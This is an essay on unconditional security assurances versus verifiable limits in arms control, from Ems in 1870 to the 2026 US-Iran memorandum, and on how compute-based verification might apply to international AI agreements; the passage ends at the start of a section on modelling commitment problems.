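# Unconditional security assurances and verifiable commitments in arms control and AI agreements

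## Assurances, guarantees and verified limits

A security assurance is a state's promise about how it will act towards another state, most commonly a promise not to attack it. Governments often want a rival to make that promise permanent and unconditional. Arms control treaties mostly set narrower obligations, such as a ceiling on missile launchers, and give each side some way to check that the other complies. Researchers and officials now face the same choice between broad promises and verifiable limits in agreements on artificial intelligence (AI).

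Suppose states A and B could each build a missile force large enough to cripple the other, but both would be safer and richer if neither did. A asks B to promise that it will never misuse its strength. B's government may agree and mean it, but A still has to plan for B's next government, for a crisis in which B's generals see an advantage in striking first, and for the chance that B lied. The promise also gives A nothing to inspect and leaves B to decide what counts as misuse. So A builds missiles, B responds by building its own, and both end up with forces they would rather not have. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides would prefer to conflict fails because one of them will later have reason to break it and nothing can stop it.

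States have less reason to break an agreement when they can see what the other side is doing. Baker (2023) argues in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that when states cannot detect cheating quickly and reliably, they are less deterred from it and cheating is less likely to be stopped. They also have more reason to cheat before the other side does, which can lead even a state that would prefer to keep the agreement to break it.

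### Three things B could offer

"We will not attack you" is a security assurance. "We will defend you if someone attacks you" is a security guarantee, which is stronger than an assurance in diplomatic usage. "We hold no more than 800 launchers, and you may come and count them" is a verified limit. If state A fears an attack by state B, B can offer A both an assurance and a verified limit. A guarantee against B has to come from a third state, and A must then trust that state's promise instead of B's.

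The distinction between an assurance and a guarantee mattered a great deal to Ukraine, which had some 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory when the Soviet Union collapsed. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, the United States, Russia and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's independence and borders and not to use force against it. Steven Pifer, who took part in the negotiations for Washington, said in a panel discussion transcribed in Brookings' *The Budapest Memorandum at 20* (2014) that to an American, a guarantee means a commitment of military force, like the one NATO allies, Japan and South Korea have. Ukraine received a lesser commitment, and in Pifer's words the "82nd Airborne was not coming".

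Ukrainian and Russian each use a single word for both "assurance" and "guarantee". Pifer recalled that he and the heads of the other two delegations agreed in Moscow in January 1994 that the word would have the meaning of the English "assurance". According to *Assurances Are Not Guarantees*, an article on the memorandum's lesson for nonproliferation, American officials read that understanding into the formal record. But Oleksandr Zaytsev, a Ukrainian historian on the Brookings panel, said that most Ukrainians, himself included, had believed they held guarantees. He quoted former president Leonid Kuchma, who signed the memorandum, as having thought that Ukraine would need no army.

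The article says a guarantee commits the guarantor to defend or intervene, which slightly oversimplifies the matter. As Pifer pointed out, even Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, the standard example of a guarantee, lets the allies decide how to respond to an attack. Unlike the Budapest Memorandum, however, Article 5 carries a shared expectation that the response will include force.

A verified limit differs from both an assurance and a guarantee. The model for it here is New START, which Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed in 2010. Article II allowed each side 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers in all, deployed or not. These limits applied to the number of weapons and not to what either government intended to do with them, so a state could comply fully and still attack.

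### Four properties of a promise

People who ask for a "real" or "firm" commitment may want it to be unconditional, permanent, legally binding or checkable, and a commitment can have any one of these properties without the others. An unconditional promise holds whatever the other side does and however circumstances change. A permanent promise has no end date. Breaking a legally binding promise violates the law. If a promise is checkable, outsiders can find evidence of whether the promiser keeps it.

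The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted missile defences, was permanent but not unconditional. It had no end date, but either party could leave if it judged its supreme interests to be at risk. A term that lets a party leave lawfully, usually after a fixed period of notice, is called a withdrawal clause. According to TASS's *Strategic arms agreements between the Soviet Union/Russia and the US*, the treaty ended in June 2002 after the United States withdrew, citing the need for protection from North Korea and Iran. A commitment can also be unconditional but temporary, such as "for the next five years we will not fire first, whatever you do". New START was neither permanent nor unconditional. It ran for ten years, with one possible extension of up to five, and Article XIV let a party withdraw on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme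 interests.

A commitment can also be legally binding without being verifiable. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. *Verification for Outer Space Security* (2024), a background paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), compares it with other treaties and shows that it requires no declarations and has no international monitoring process. To check compliance, states must rely largely on their own intelligence or ask the Security Council to investigate.

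The Hague Code of Conduct is a voluntary agreement in which states commit to announcing missile launches beforehand. Anyone with radar can check whether a launch was announced in advance. Eurasia Review's *More Than 40 Countries Urge 24-Hour Notice Before Ballistic Missile Tests* (2026) reports 140 participants, including Russia. China, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan have not joined.

A commitment to a limit can also outlast the inspections that verify it. On-site inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, but the Kremlin emphasised that it was not withdrawing and would respect the treaty's caps, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). The warhead ceiling therefore remained in the treaty's last years, although American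 inspectors could not count the warheads on Russian missiles. Satellites could still observe silos and submarines. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

The most strongly worded assurances often come with the fewest concrete commitments. At their summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The statement had no end date or conditions, but it also came with no limit on any weapon and no timetable for the dialogue they announced alongside it, and Putin acknowledged afterwards that nobody would have to comply with the summit's decisions, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

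### Intentions, capabilities and notice

Whether a promise can be checked depends largely on what it is about. Some promises are about intentions, meaning what a state will choose to do with the means it has. Examples include a promise not to attack and the negative security assurance, a nuclear-armed state's promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against states without them. Outsiders can find only weak evidence of whether a state will keep such promises. Troop movements and stockpiles may raise or lower suspicion, but the same tanks can be used for defence or invasion, and a state waiting for a chance to attack can behave well for years, just as an honest state would. Proof usually comes only when the promise is broken, as it did for Ukraine in 2014, when Russia seized Crimea.

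A recent promise about military AI has the same weakness. According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that no major military operation should start without a human being involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the promise ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring it from outside seems very difficult, because monitors would need to know who or what made a choice inside a command post.

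A limit on capabilities applies to what a state has, such as launchers, warheads and stocks of uranium. These are physical objects, so other states can gather direct, though never perfect, evidence about them. The limit doesn't reveal a state's motives, but it makes them matter less, because other states don't need to know what it wants if it lacks the means to do the most serious harm.

Some treaties combine promises about intent with limits that can be verified. The chemical and biological weapons conventions both define a weapon partly by purpose, so a substance that is lawful in a laboratory may be unlawful in a shell. According to UNIDIR, the chemical convention addresses this difficulty by listing particular chemicals in an annex and requiring states to make declarations and admit inspectors. The prohibition still depends on intent, but much of the routine checking covers named substances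 and declared activities. The biological convention has no comparable verification system.

A duty to give notice restricts neither a state's intentions nor its capabilities, since the state may build and test what it likes so long as it tells others first. Gokce (2026) reports in *41 nations urge 24-hour advance notice for ballistic missile, space launches* that 41 countries asked nuclear-armed states in August 2026 for at least 24 hours' warning of long-range missile and space launches, and insisted that such arrangements "do not constrain any nation's military development". China, which had told several Pacific countries of a submarine missile test only hours before it took place, rejected the statement. Compliance with a duty to give notice is easy to verify when the event is as visible as a missile launch, but much harder when the event happens indoors.

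### How states check

Verification means collecting and assessing evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. UNIDIR divides it into three phases: monitoring what the parties do, analysing the results, and reaching a judgement on compliance. The judgement is often political because governments weigh other considerations alongside the data.

The oldest verification tools are national technical means, a state's own monitoring systems, such as satellites, that work without the other side granting access. The ABM Treaty relied on them alone, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's systems or hide things from them. On-site inspection, in which foreign officials enter a facility, is the most intrusive tool. Inspectors can determine things that a photograph can't show, such as how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone.

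Under New START, each side first declared its weapons and bases in a shared database, then sent notifications as the data changed. Each side used satellites to look for anything that did not match the declarations. Inspectors visited missile, submarine and air bases to compare the declared numbers with what was there. They also visited other listed facilities to check stored weapons or confirm that old ones had been converted or eliminated. These were all declared sites, meaning facilities that a party has reported under an agreement and opened to agreed checks. The treaty gave neither side the right to demand a visit to an undeclared site on suspicion, so finding a secret base would have depended on satellites and spies.

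Much of the treaty's text consists of rules that make counting possible. A missile silo began to count when its door was first installed and closed, and a submarine's launch tubes when the submarine was first launched. A bomber counted as one warhead however many it could carry, so the official total was somewhat lower than the real one. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the treaty required monitoring of non-deployed missiles but did not limit their number. The negotiators chose things that the other side could count and accepted some loss of accuracy.

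No verification system catches everything, and UN members have accepted this since a 1978 General Assembly session. They settled on the aim of timely detection, which means finding a violation early enough for the other side to respond before the violator benefits. How early that is depends on breakout time, the time a state needs, once it decides to break a limit, to gain the advantage the limit was meant to deny. Suppose state B is allowed 800 launchers and would need 1,200 to disarm state A in a first strike. If B can build the other 400 in two years, its breakout time is two years. Detection after six months is timely if A needs another year to respond, but too late if A needs another two.

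### The same terms applied to AI

An AI model comes out of a training run, the computation by which a developer produces the model from data. Large runs need thousands of specialised chips working together, housed in data centres, which supply them with power and cooling. Compute is the general word for this processing power, whether it goes into training a system or running it. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, and the size of a run is its total FLOP:

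total FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed actually achieved × seconds of running time

Ten thousand chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 per cent of full speed for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Twice as many chips would do the same work in half the time. A cap on the size of a run is therefore different from a cap on chips, although a state with few chips cannot finish a very large run quickly.

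Baker concentrates on chips because the most compute-intensive AI development needs large numbers of specialised ones, which makes them a physical bottleneck similar to weapon-usable nuclear material. International inspectors track uranium and plutonium mainly because getting such material is the hardest step towards a bomb, while designing and assembling one is comparatively simple. One rule Baker imagines would require an independent safety auditor to approve in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of compute, known as a compute threshold. The threshold would have to change over time because better algorithms let developers do more with less compute.

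The earlier distinctions also apply to AI agreements. "We will not use AI to attack your power grid" is a promise about intentions. "We will train no model with more than 10^26 FLOP" limits a capability, at least roughly, and "we will tell you before we start such a run" is a duty to give notice. But a training run is much harder to observe than a missile in a silo. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an inspector standing in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. In the group's view, good verification should let one party show another that it follows the rules while both keep their most important secrets. The group warns that without such verification, countries might refuse to restrain their own companies because they cannot see whether rivals are restraining theirs.

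A state in A's position therefore needs to know whether a rival can credibly make an unconditional and permanent promise. If the rival cannot, A needs to know what weaker, verifiable commitment would be enough to make its own restraint safe.

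## Demands for a promise for all time, from 1870 to 2026

Governments have often asked other states for permanent promises, and the best-known of these requests ended badly. What the other side had already conceded matters in each case, because a government that keeps asking after getting what it needed may want something other than security. Failed demands attract more attention than successful ones, so the cases below include two promises that states gave and kept.

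### Ems, 1870

In 1870 Spain had no monarch and offered its throne to Prince Leopold, who came from the Catholic branch of the Hohenzollerns, Prussia's ruling family. Napoleon III of France did not want a Hohenzollern on his southern border as well as his eastern one, and his ministers protested and hinted at war. Under this pressure, Leopold withdrew his acceptance, and King Wilhelm I of Prussia gave the withdrawal his "entire and unreserved approval".

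The French foreign minister, the Duc de Gramont, then asked for more. On 13 July his ambassador, Vincent Benedetti, stopped Wilhelm on the promenade at Ems, a spa town, and asked him to promise never again to consent to a Hohenzollern candidature in Spain. Wilhelm politely refused. According to the telegram one of his officials sent to Berlin, he replied that it was "neither right nor possible" to make such commitments *à tout jamais*, for all time. When Leopold's father confirmed the withdrawal later that day, the king sent an adjutant to tell Benedetti that he had nothing more to say.

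Chancellor Otto von Bismarck cut the conciliatory phrases from the telegram and gave the press a version in which Benedetti seemed more demanding and the king more abrupt. The French news agency Havas left the German word *Adjutant* untranslated. In French, the word means a non-commissioned officer, so Parisian readers thought the king had deliberately insulted their ambassador. France declared war on 19 July and lost.

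The refusal alone does not explain the war. Many historians hold that Napoleon had already chosen to fight, to steady his regime and keep France's position in Europe, and that France went to war because it expected to win. The French ministers were less decided, since on 14 July they briefly considered calling for a European congress instead. But the promise would have done little for French security. Even without it, France would have noticed a new candidature, because a prince cannot take a throne in secret, and could have threatened war again, as it had just done successfully. The promise would mainly have given Napoleon's government a public Prussian climbdown.

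### France after the First World War

France had much better reasons for its demands in 1919. Germany had invaded it twice in fifty years, and about 1.4 million French soldiers had died in the second war. Marshal Ferdinand Foch, who had commanded the Allied armies, wanted to move Germany's western frontier to the Rhine and keep Allied troops on the river permanently. Germany had to limit its army to 100,000 men, give up its air force, and keep its troops out of the Rhineland, parts of which the Allies would occupy for up to fifteen years. French leaders did not think this was enough, because Germany still had far more people and industry than France, and the limits would last only as long as someone enforced them.

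Woodrow Wilson and David Lloyd George refused to take the Rhineland from Germany and instead offered France a guarantee that the United States and Britain would come to its aid if Germany attacked without provocation. Prime Minister Georges Clemenceau accepted and gave up his demand for a Rhine frontier. The three governments signed the guarantee treaties on 28 June 1919, the same day as the Treaty of Versailles, but the British one would take effect only if the American one did. The US Senate rejected the Versailles treaty twice and never voted on the guarantee, so Britain's promise lapsed as well.

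France then settled for weaker promises. At Locarno in 1925, Germany, France and Belgium agreed not to attack one another, and Britain and Italy guaranteed their borders and the demilitarised Rhineland. The guarantee protected France and Germany equally against attack by the other, so British officers could not plan with the French for a German attack. It did not cover Germany's border with Poland, which German governments still disputed. The Allied inspectors checking German disarmament left in January 1927.

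A few months later the French foreign minister, Aristide Briand, proposed that France and the United States renounce war against each other. Frank Kellogg, the American secretary of state, suspected that Briand really wanted an alliance and suggested inviting every other country to join. Fifteen states, including Germany, Italy and Japan, signed the resulting Kellogg-Briand Pact in August 1928, renouncing war as an instrument of national policy. The pact had no end date or withdrawal clause, but it also had no inspectors or penalties. Japan invaded Manchuria three years later. In March 1936 German troops marched into the Rhineland, in breach of Versailles and Locarno, and neither France nor Britain used force to remove them.

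Few people doubt that France was sincere. It first asked for a river border that its own troops could defend, but it accepted one substitute after another and within nine years had signed a declaration that nobody had to enforce. Locarno did improve relations for some years, and Germany joined the League of Nations in 1926, but Germany invaded France again in 1940.

### Russia's draft treaties of 2021

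On 17 December 2021, with some 100,000 troops near Ukraine, Russia published two draft agreements, one with the United States and one with NATO. Under the second, NATO's members would have promised to admit no more states, including Ukraine. Those that were already members in May 1997 would also have had to withdraw the forces they had since placed further east.

Vladimir Putin wanted a written, legally binding promise. He argued that Western leaders had broken spoken assurances from 1990 that NATO would not expand, although Western governments deny ever making such a commitment. Four days after the drafts appeared, he told his defence officials that even legal guarantees would not be completely reliable, because the United States easily left treaties that no longer interested it. Russia's own draft agreement with NATO contained a withdrawal clause, with thirty days' notice suggested in brackets.

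NATO had already partly addressed Russian concerns. In 1997 its members declared that they did not intend to put nuclear weapons on new members' territory, and that in the circumstances then foreseeable they would not permanently station substantial combat forces there. In 2008 they announced that Ukraine and Georgia would one day join, but they set no date and never gave either country the formal plan that usually comes before membership. Joe Biden said in January 2022 that Ukraine was not very likely to join in the near term. Moscow was asking NATO to rule out membership permanently rather than just delay it.

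The United States and NATO replied in writing on 26 January. They refused to rule out new members, because they held that each state chooses its own alliances, but they offered talks on measures that both sides could check. For example, Russia could have confirmed that missile-defence bases in Romania and Poland held no Tomahawk cruise missiles, in return for similar access to two Russian bases. Moscow answered that the West had ignored its main demands, and on 24 February it invaded Ukraine.

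Scholars still dispute whether the demand was a pretext. Russian leaders had objected to NATO's enlargement since the 1990s, and the American political scientist John Mearsheimer argues that the prospect of Ukraine in NATO was the main cause of the war. But Putin massed his troops before he published his terms, which NATO was almost certain to reject, and in July 2021 he had written that Russians and Ukrainians were one people. People close to the Russian leadership later told reporters that Putin's envoy Dmitry Kozak had obtained Ukraine's provisional agreement to stay out of NATO, and that Putin invaded anyway. The Kremlin denied this. Russia also reacted fairly mildly when Finland joined NATO in 2023, although the two countries share a border of some 1,300 kilometres. The grievance was probably real, but a promise about NATO would probably not have prevented the invasion.

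### Iran's request to the Biden administration

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits and inspections in return for relief from sanctions. Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to it. When talks on reviving the deal began in Vienna in April 2021, Biden's negotiators offered to rejoin and to lift the sanctions that Trump had reimposed. Iran also wanted a guarantee that no future administration would leave, partly because foreign companies would hesitate to invest in Iran if American sanctions might return after the next election.

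Washington replied that a president could not bind his successors. According to Trita Parsi, a Washington analyst who spoke to diplomats on both sides, Iran's negotiators then asked Biden to commit himself at least for the rest of his term, as long as Iran complied, but he would not make even that a legal commitment. He did make a political commitment in October 2021, in a joint statement with the leaders of Britain, France and Germany, to return to full compliance and stay there so long as Iran did the same.

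The pledge never took effect because the two sides did not revive the deal. Talks stalled in September 2022, partly over inspectors' questions about traces of uranium at sites Iran had not declared. Even if the talks had succeeded, Biden's pledge would have run out in January 2025, when Trump returned to office.

Some Western diplomats suspected Iran of stalling, because in the month the talks opened it had begun enriching uranium to 60 per cent, far above the level used in ordinary power stations. But the United States had abandoned the same deal three years earlier, and Iran was willing to reduce its demand. Its negotiators also reportedly asked to keep advanced centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, in sealed storage inside the country. Iran could then have restarted them quickly if the United States left again, so this protection would not have depended on a president's promise.

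### Iran and the United States in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. After a ceasefire in April, Vice President JD Vance spent 21 hours in talks with Iranian officials in Islamabad and left without a deal. Geo News' *'Final and best offer'* (2026) reports that he wanted "a fundamental commitment of will" from Iran not to build a nuclear weapon, and that he wanted it to hold "for the long term", not just for the next two years. He also asked Iran not to seek the tools for building one quickly.

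Iran had already promised not to seek nuclear weapons. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 as a state without them, and in the 2015 deal it declared that it would "under no circumstances" ever seek them. Vance's request about the tools for making them was more useful to Washington, because inspectors can look for centrifuges and enriched uranium.

On 17 June the two countries signed an interim accord, the Islamabad Memorandum. Geo News' *Text of US-Iran memorandum of understanding released by US* (2026) gives the wording that an American official read to reporters. In the memorandum's first paragraph, the parties declared an "immediate and permanent termination" of military operations and promised "from now on" not to start a war against each other or threaten force. Iran's state news agency published the same pledge, according to Xinhua's *Iran's official news agency releases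 full text of U.S.-Iran MoU* (2026).

Most of the other terms were temporary or unfinished. The parties gave themselves sixty days to negotiate a final deal and could extend the period if both agreed. Iran would use its "best efforts" to let commercial ships pass safely through the Strait of Hormuz, free of charge for the same sixty days. It reaffirmed that it would not develop nuclear weapons, and it agreed at least to dilute its enriched uranium under the supervision of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. The two sides left future enrichment to the final deal. Washington would waive sanctions temporarily but not end them permanently, as AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) noted. The parties agreed to set up a mechanism to monitor the accord, but the text did not describe how it would work or who would settle disputes.

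After attacks on three tankers in the strait, the United States struck more than 80 Iranian military targets and reinstated sanctions on new Iranian oil sales. The strikes began on 7 July, 20 days after the signing, according to Xinhua's *Is the U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding still alive?* (2026). Business Standard's *US-Iran conflict* reports that Washington called the tanker attacks a direct violation of the accord, while Tehran said the American strikes broke the first paragraph. Trump declared the ceasefire "over" on 8 July, according to ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026). The United States then restored its naval blockade of Iran's ports. An Iranian deputy foreign minister said this had "in a way, dismantled" the memorandum, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US reports 'wave of strikes' on Iran as war returns* (2026).

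Each side then asked the other for firmer promises. Washington wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its enriched uranium and not resume enrichment, according to a single unnamed source cited by Al Arabiya English and relayed in Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wanted assurances against another war and asked what the point of an agreement would be "if it is violated two months later and war resumes". He was willing to negotiate over the uranium enriched to 60 per cent but not to send it abroad. Iran's security chief repeated that refusal in RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

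Khaleej Times' *Explained* (2026) gives seven Iranian conditions for peace, including an end to American attacks, though Tehran has published no official list. The article also reports that on 1 November Trump said the United States still had one or two targets in Iran to "take care of". Iran would have found a new American assurance hard to believe after that statement.

Qatar tried to find smaller steps and presented a draft peace plan in late October, which a senior Iranian official called unacceptable, according to Reuters' *Qatari mediators return to Tehran to push for US-Iran deal, official says* (2026). A later interim draft relied less on promises about the distant future. Under that draft, Xinhua's *美国与斡旋方协调沟通 美伊谈判现转机？* (2026) reports, citing the Associated Press, the United States would lift its blockade and release some frozen Iranian assets, and Iran would let IAEA inspectors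 into the bombed nuclear sites. Iran would then reopen the strait under an arrangement with Oman, to which Washington objected, and nuclear talks would follow.

According to Xinhua, Iran was still studying this draft on 5 December and the White House had not responded. On 4 December, Ravid (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the two sides had no direct talks planned. Iran wanted Washington to lift sanctions and end the blockade before any meeting, and American officials refused to make concessions just to get one. Trump had said he would not decide on his next steps before the new year.

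Both demands seem to reflect real concerns. Iran had already been attacked and wanted protection from another attack, and the United States had good reason to worry about uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Washington had not always insisted on a ban on enrichment, since it signed the June accord without one. Its interest in compromise may have faded since then. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) reports that by late August Trump no longer wanted to revive the accord on its original terms and preferred economic pressure.

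### Two promises that lasted

Austria made a promise for all time in 1955 and has kept it. Soviet, American, British and French troops had occupied the country since 1945, and the Soviet Union made permanent neutrality a condition for leaving. Austria had offered in 1954 to stay out of military alliances, but the Soviet Union still wanted to keep some troops there. In April 1955 Austrian leaders agreed in Moscow to neutrality on the Swiss model. The occupying armies left, and on 26 October the Austrian parliament passed a constitutional law that barred the country from ever joining a military alliance or allowing foreign bases on its soil.

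The Soviet Union was serious enough about its demand to give up territory in return. Austria's compliance was also easy to observe, since a state cannot join NATO or host a foreign base for long without others noticing. Critics say that Austria has diluted its neutrality since it joined the European Union in 1995 and began to take part in the Union's security policy, but seventy years after the law passed, Austria still belonged to no military alliance. Parliament could have repealed the law with a two-thirds majority but chose not to, partly because neutrality became popular with voters.

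Germany made a similar promise in 1990, when Poland wanted it to accept their common border for good before East and West Germany united. West Germany had accepted the border in a treaty of 1970, but it maintained that only a united Germany could settle the matter finally. Chancellor Helmut Kohl hesitated because many of his voters came from families that Poland had expelled from the lands beyond the border, but he then agreed. In the treaty on unification with the four wartime Allies, Germany declared that it had no territorial claims on other states and would never make any, and it has made none since.

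Poland's request was much like Gramont's at Ems, since both governments wanted a lasting renunciation of something the other side had more or less given up already. But Gramont offered Wilhelm nothing in return, whereas Kohl needed the Allies' consent to unite Germany, and a settled border with Poland helped him get it. The Soviet Union also withdrew its army promptly in return for Austria's promise. Other countries could easily see if Austria or Germany broke its promise, and both soon gave up very little by keeping them.

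Being able to see a breach was not enough by itself to secure a promise. France would have seen a new Hohenzollern candidature, and Russia would have seen a new member join NATO, but Prussia and NATO still refused to rule these out forever. A refusal also does not prove bad intentions. Biden could have meant to stay in the nuclear deal and still have been unable to promise that the next president would.

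A government's response to a substitute is a better clue to whether its demand is sincere. Clemenceau gave up his demand for the Rhine in exchange for a guarantee, and Iran reduced its request to a promise covering a single presidential term. But Russia dismissed the offer to inspect missile bases, and Gramont kept pressing his demand after Leopold had withdrawn. The clue can mislead, because a government that really fears its rival may reject a weak substitute for good reason, as France might have done at Locarno.

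The Islamabad Memorandum failed for a different reason. Both sides made the permanent promise, but they had not agreed on what Iran's "best efforts" in the strait required or who would decide whether Iran had made them. Within three weeks, each could accuse the other of breaking the accord first.

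## Whether a state can bind its own future conduct

Clearer drafting might have helped the Islamabad Memorandum, but it could not have assured either government that the other would still keep the agreement once breaking it paid. Many philosophers and political scientists doubt that any wording could. Their argument has four premises:

1. No authority above states enforces their promises.
2. States' interests change, and states keep treaties only while their interests support them.
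3. A government cannot fully bind its successors.
4. Other states cannot observe a government's present intentions.

A government cannot make its promise credible by strengthening the wording, because all four reasons for doubt remain even if it adds "forever" or "under any circumstances". But there is a good objection to each reason, and some of the objections point to things that do make promises more credible.

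### No authority above states

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that when two parties each promise to do something later, and nobody above them can compel them, any reasonable suspicion makes the agreement void, because whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will follow. He thought kings stood in this position towards one another. The International Court of Justice can now hear disputes between states, but only if those states have accepted its jurisdiction. The UN Security Council can order sanctions or the use of force, but each of its five permanent members can veto action against itself.

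Hobbes held that suspicion of the other party could void an agreement only if it came from something that happened after the agreement was made, since a party with earlier doubts should not have agreed. He also held that once one side has performed, the other must too. Austria still had to perform in 1955, after Soviet troops had left and before its parliament passed the neutrality law.

States can also punish one another without a court. A government that cheats will find it harder to get its next agreement, and other countries may cut off trade or freeze its assets. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) accepts that reputation can make a state's word credible if the state deals with others often enough in similar situations.

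He also describes a case in which reputation fails. Two gunslingers would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. Expecting to be neighbours for a long time does not help, because the victim of the first betrayal will be dead and unable to retaliate. Reputation is therefore better at protecting a fishing agreement than a promise not to launch a disarming attack.

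### Changing interests

Baruch Spinoza went further than Hobbes. In the *Political Treatise*, published posthumously in 1677, he argued that a treaty lasts only as long as the fear or hope of gain that led states to make it. Once that motive disappears, either state may leave without fairly being called treacherous, since the other was free to do the same.

Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state end or leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. A state cannot use the rule if its own breach caused the change. It also cannot use the rule against a treaty that establishes a border, so Germany could not use it to reopen its border with Poland.

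According to Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62*, states may invoke a fundamental change of circumstances to leave a treaty only in exceptional cases. Hungary made this argument to get out of a 1977 agreement with Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube. Communism had since fallen in both countries, but the International Court of Justice rejected the argument in 1997. The law is much stricter than Spinoza's view that a treaty binds a state only while its reasons for making it last, although a court ruling does not stop a powerful state from leaving.

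The convention also makes most treaties conditional on the other side's conduct. Under Article 60, a material breach by one party can entitle the others to suspend or end the treaty. Trans-Lex's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969* (1969) defines a material breach as an unlawful repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. The article exempts the protections for people in humanitarian treaties, especially bans on reprisals, so a state must go on treating prisoners of war humanely even if its enemy does not. An unconditional duty makes sense there because the prisoners did not commit the breach. It would make much less sense to require a state to stay at peace with a country invading it.

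Long-lived treaties are a better objection to Spinoza than the law is. In 1817 the United States and Britain, which had fought a war on the Great Lakes a few years earlier, agreed to keep only a handful of small armed ships there. The Rush-Bagot Agreement has lasted more than two centuries, although either side can leave on six months' notice. The United States gave notice in November 1864, after Confederate agents based in Canada had seized ships on Lake Erie, but decided to stay before the six months were up.

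The agreement lasted because it continued to suit both sides, as Spinoza could point out, but its own effects were part of the reason it suited them. Once neither country had a fleet on the lakes, neither needed to build one. An agreement's age alone is weaker evidence that it restrains the parties. England and Portugal have had an alliance since the fourteenth century, but in 1890 Britain threatened Portugal with force over territory in southern Africa.

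### Successors

In law, a treaty binds the state, so a new government inherits its predecessor's obligations, but the third premise is about what a new government is able to do. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) lists "the inability of one Congress to bind another" as one source of commitment problems, alongside anarchy between states and the absence of the rule of law within them. Iran faced this problem when it asked Biden for a promise that would outlast his presidency.

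A country can try to bind its future governments through its constitution, as Austria did with neutrality. Germany's Basic Law goes further and forbids any amendment that would affect certain principles, including human dignity. A government that wants to break a constitutional promise has to win a larger majority, persuade judges or act openly against the law, and each of these takes time and gives other countries warning.

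A government can still escape a promise entrenched in its constitution. Japan's 1947 constitution renounces war "forever", but in 2014 the cabinet reinterpreted it, without changing the text, to let the armed forces help defend an ally in some circumstances. In 2018 China's National People's Congress abolished the constitution's two-term limit on the presidency by 2,958 votes to 2. Constitutional promises are most credible where courts and opposition parties can stop the government from breaking them, so a state that fears an autocratic rival gains little from having the rival write its promise into a constitution.

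### Present intentions

Suppose state A would reduce its defenses if state B swore perpetual peace. An honest B would swear it, but so would a B planning an attack, so A would learn nothing from the oath.

Fearon proves a related result about crises. In his model, state B can announce what it would fight for, and state A then decides how much to demand. If the announcement itself does not affect B's payoff and A does not choose its demands at random, A demands the same amount whatever B says, and the risk of war is the same as if B had kept silent. Something similar happened in July 1914, when Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders discounted such warnings because Russia had reason to make them whether or not it would fight, and Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering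 in St. Petersburg".

Actions can be better evidence of a state's intentions than words if a state with different intentions would be reluctant to take the same actions. Fearon argues that a threat is informative only if making it has drawbacks serious enough that a less determined state might not make it. Likewise, an act is reassuring only if an aggressor would not want to take it. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, along with assault units trained to cross rivers. A government preparing a surprise attack on Western Europe would have wanted to keep all of these. Gorbachev also needed to save money, so the cuts were not clear proof of peaceful intentions, but they made a sudden attack harder whatever he intended. In *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula*, Pauly similarly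 argues that limits on conventional forces can send reassuring signals that make deterrence more stable.

The objections show that promises between states are often worth something. They matter when a state would lose a lot by breaking them, when the treaty has changed what both sides want, or when a state has given up things it would need to break them. Wording also matters if it increases what a state would lose through a breach. A ratified treaty is usually worth more than a speech because a government has put time and votes into it and will lose more by breaking it. But adding "for all time" to either one increases that loss very little.

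### The commitment problem in numbers

A commitment problem can arise even if both sides know each other's motives perfectly and neither wants war for its own sake. Fearon demonstrated this with a simple model, and Powell later showed that the same mechanism works in several kinds of conflict.

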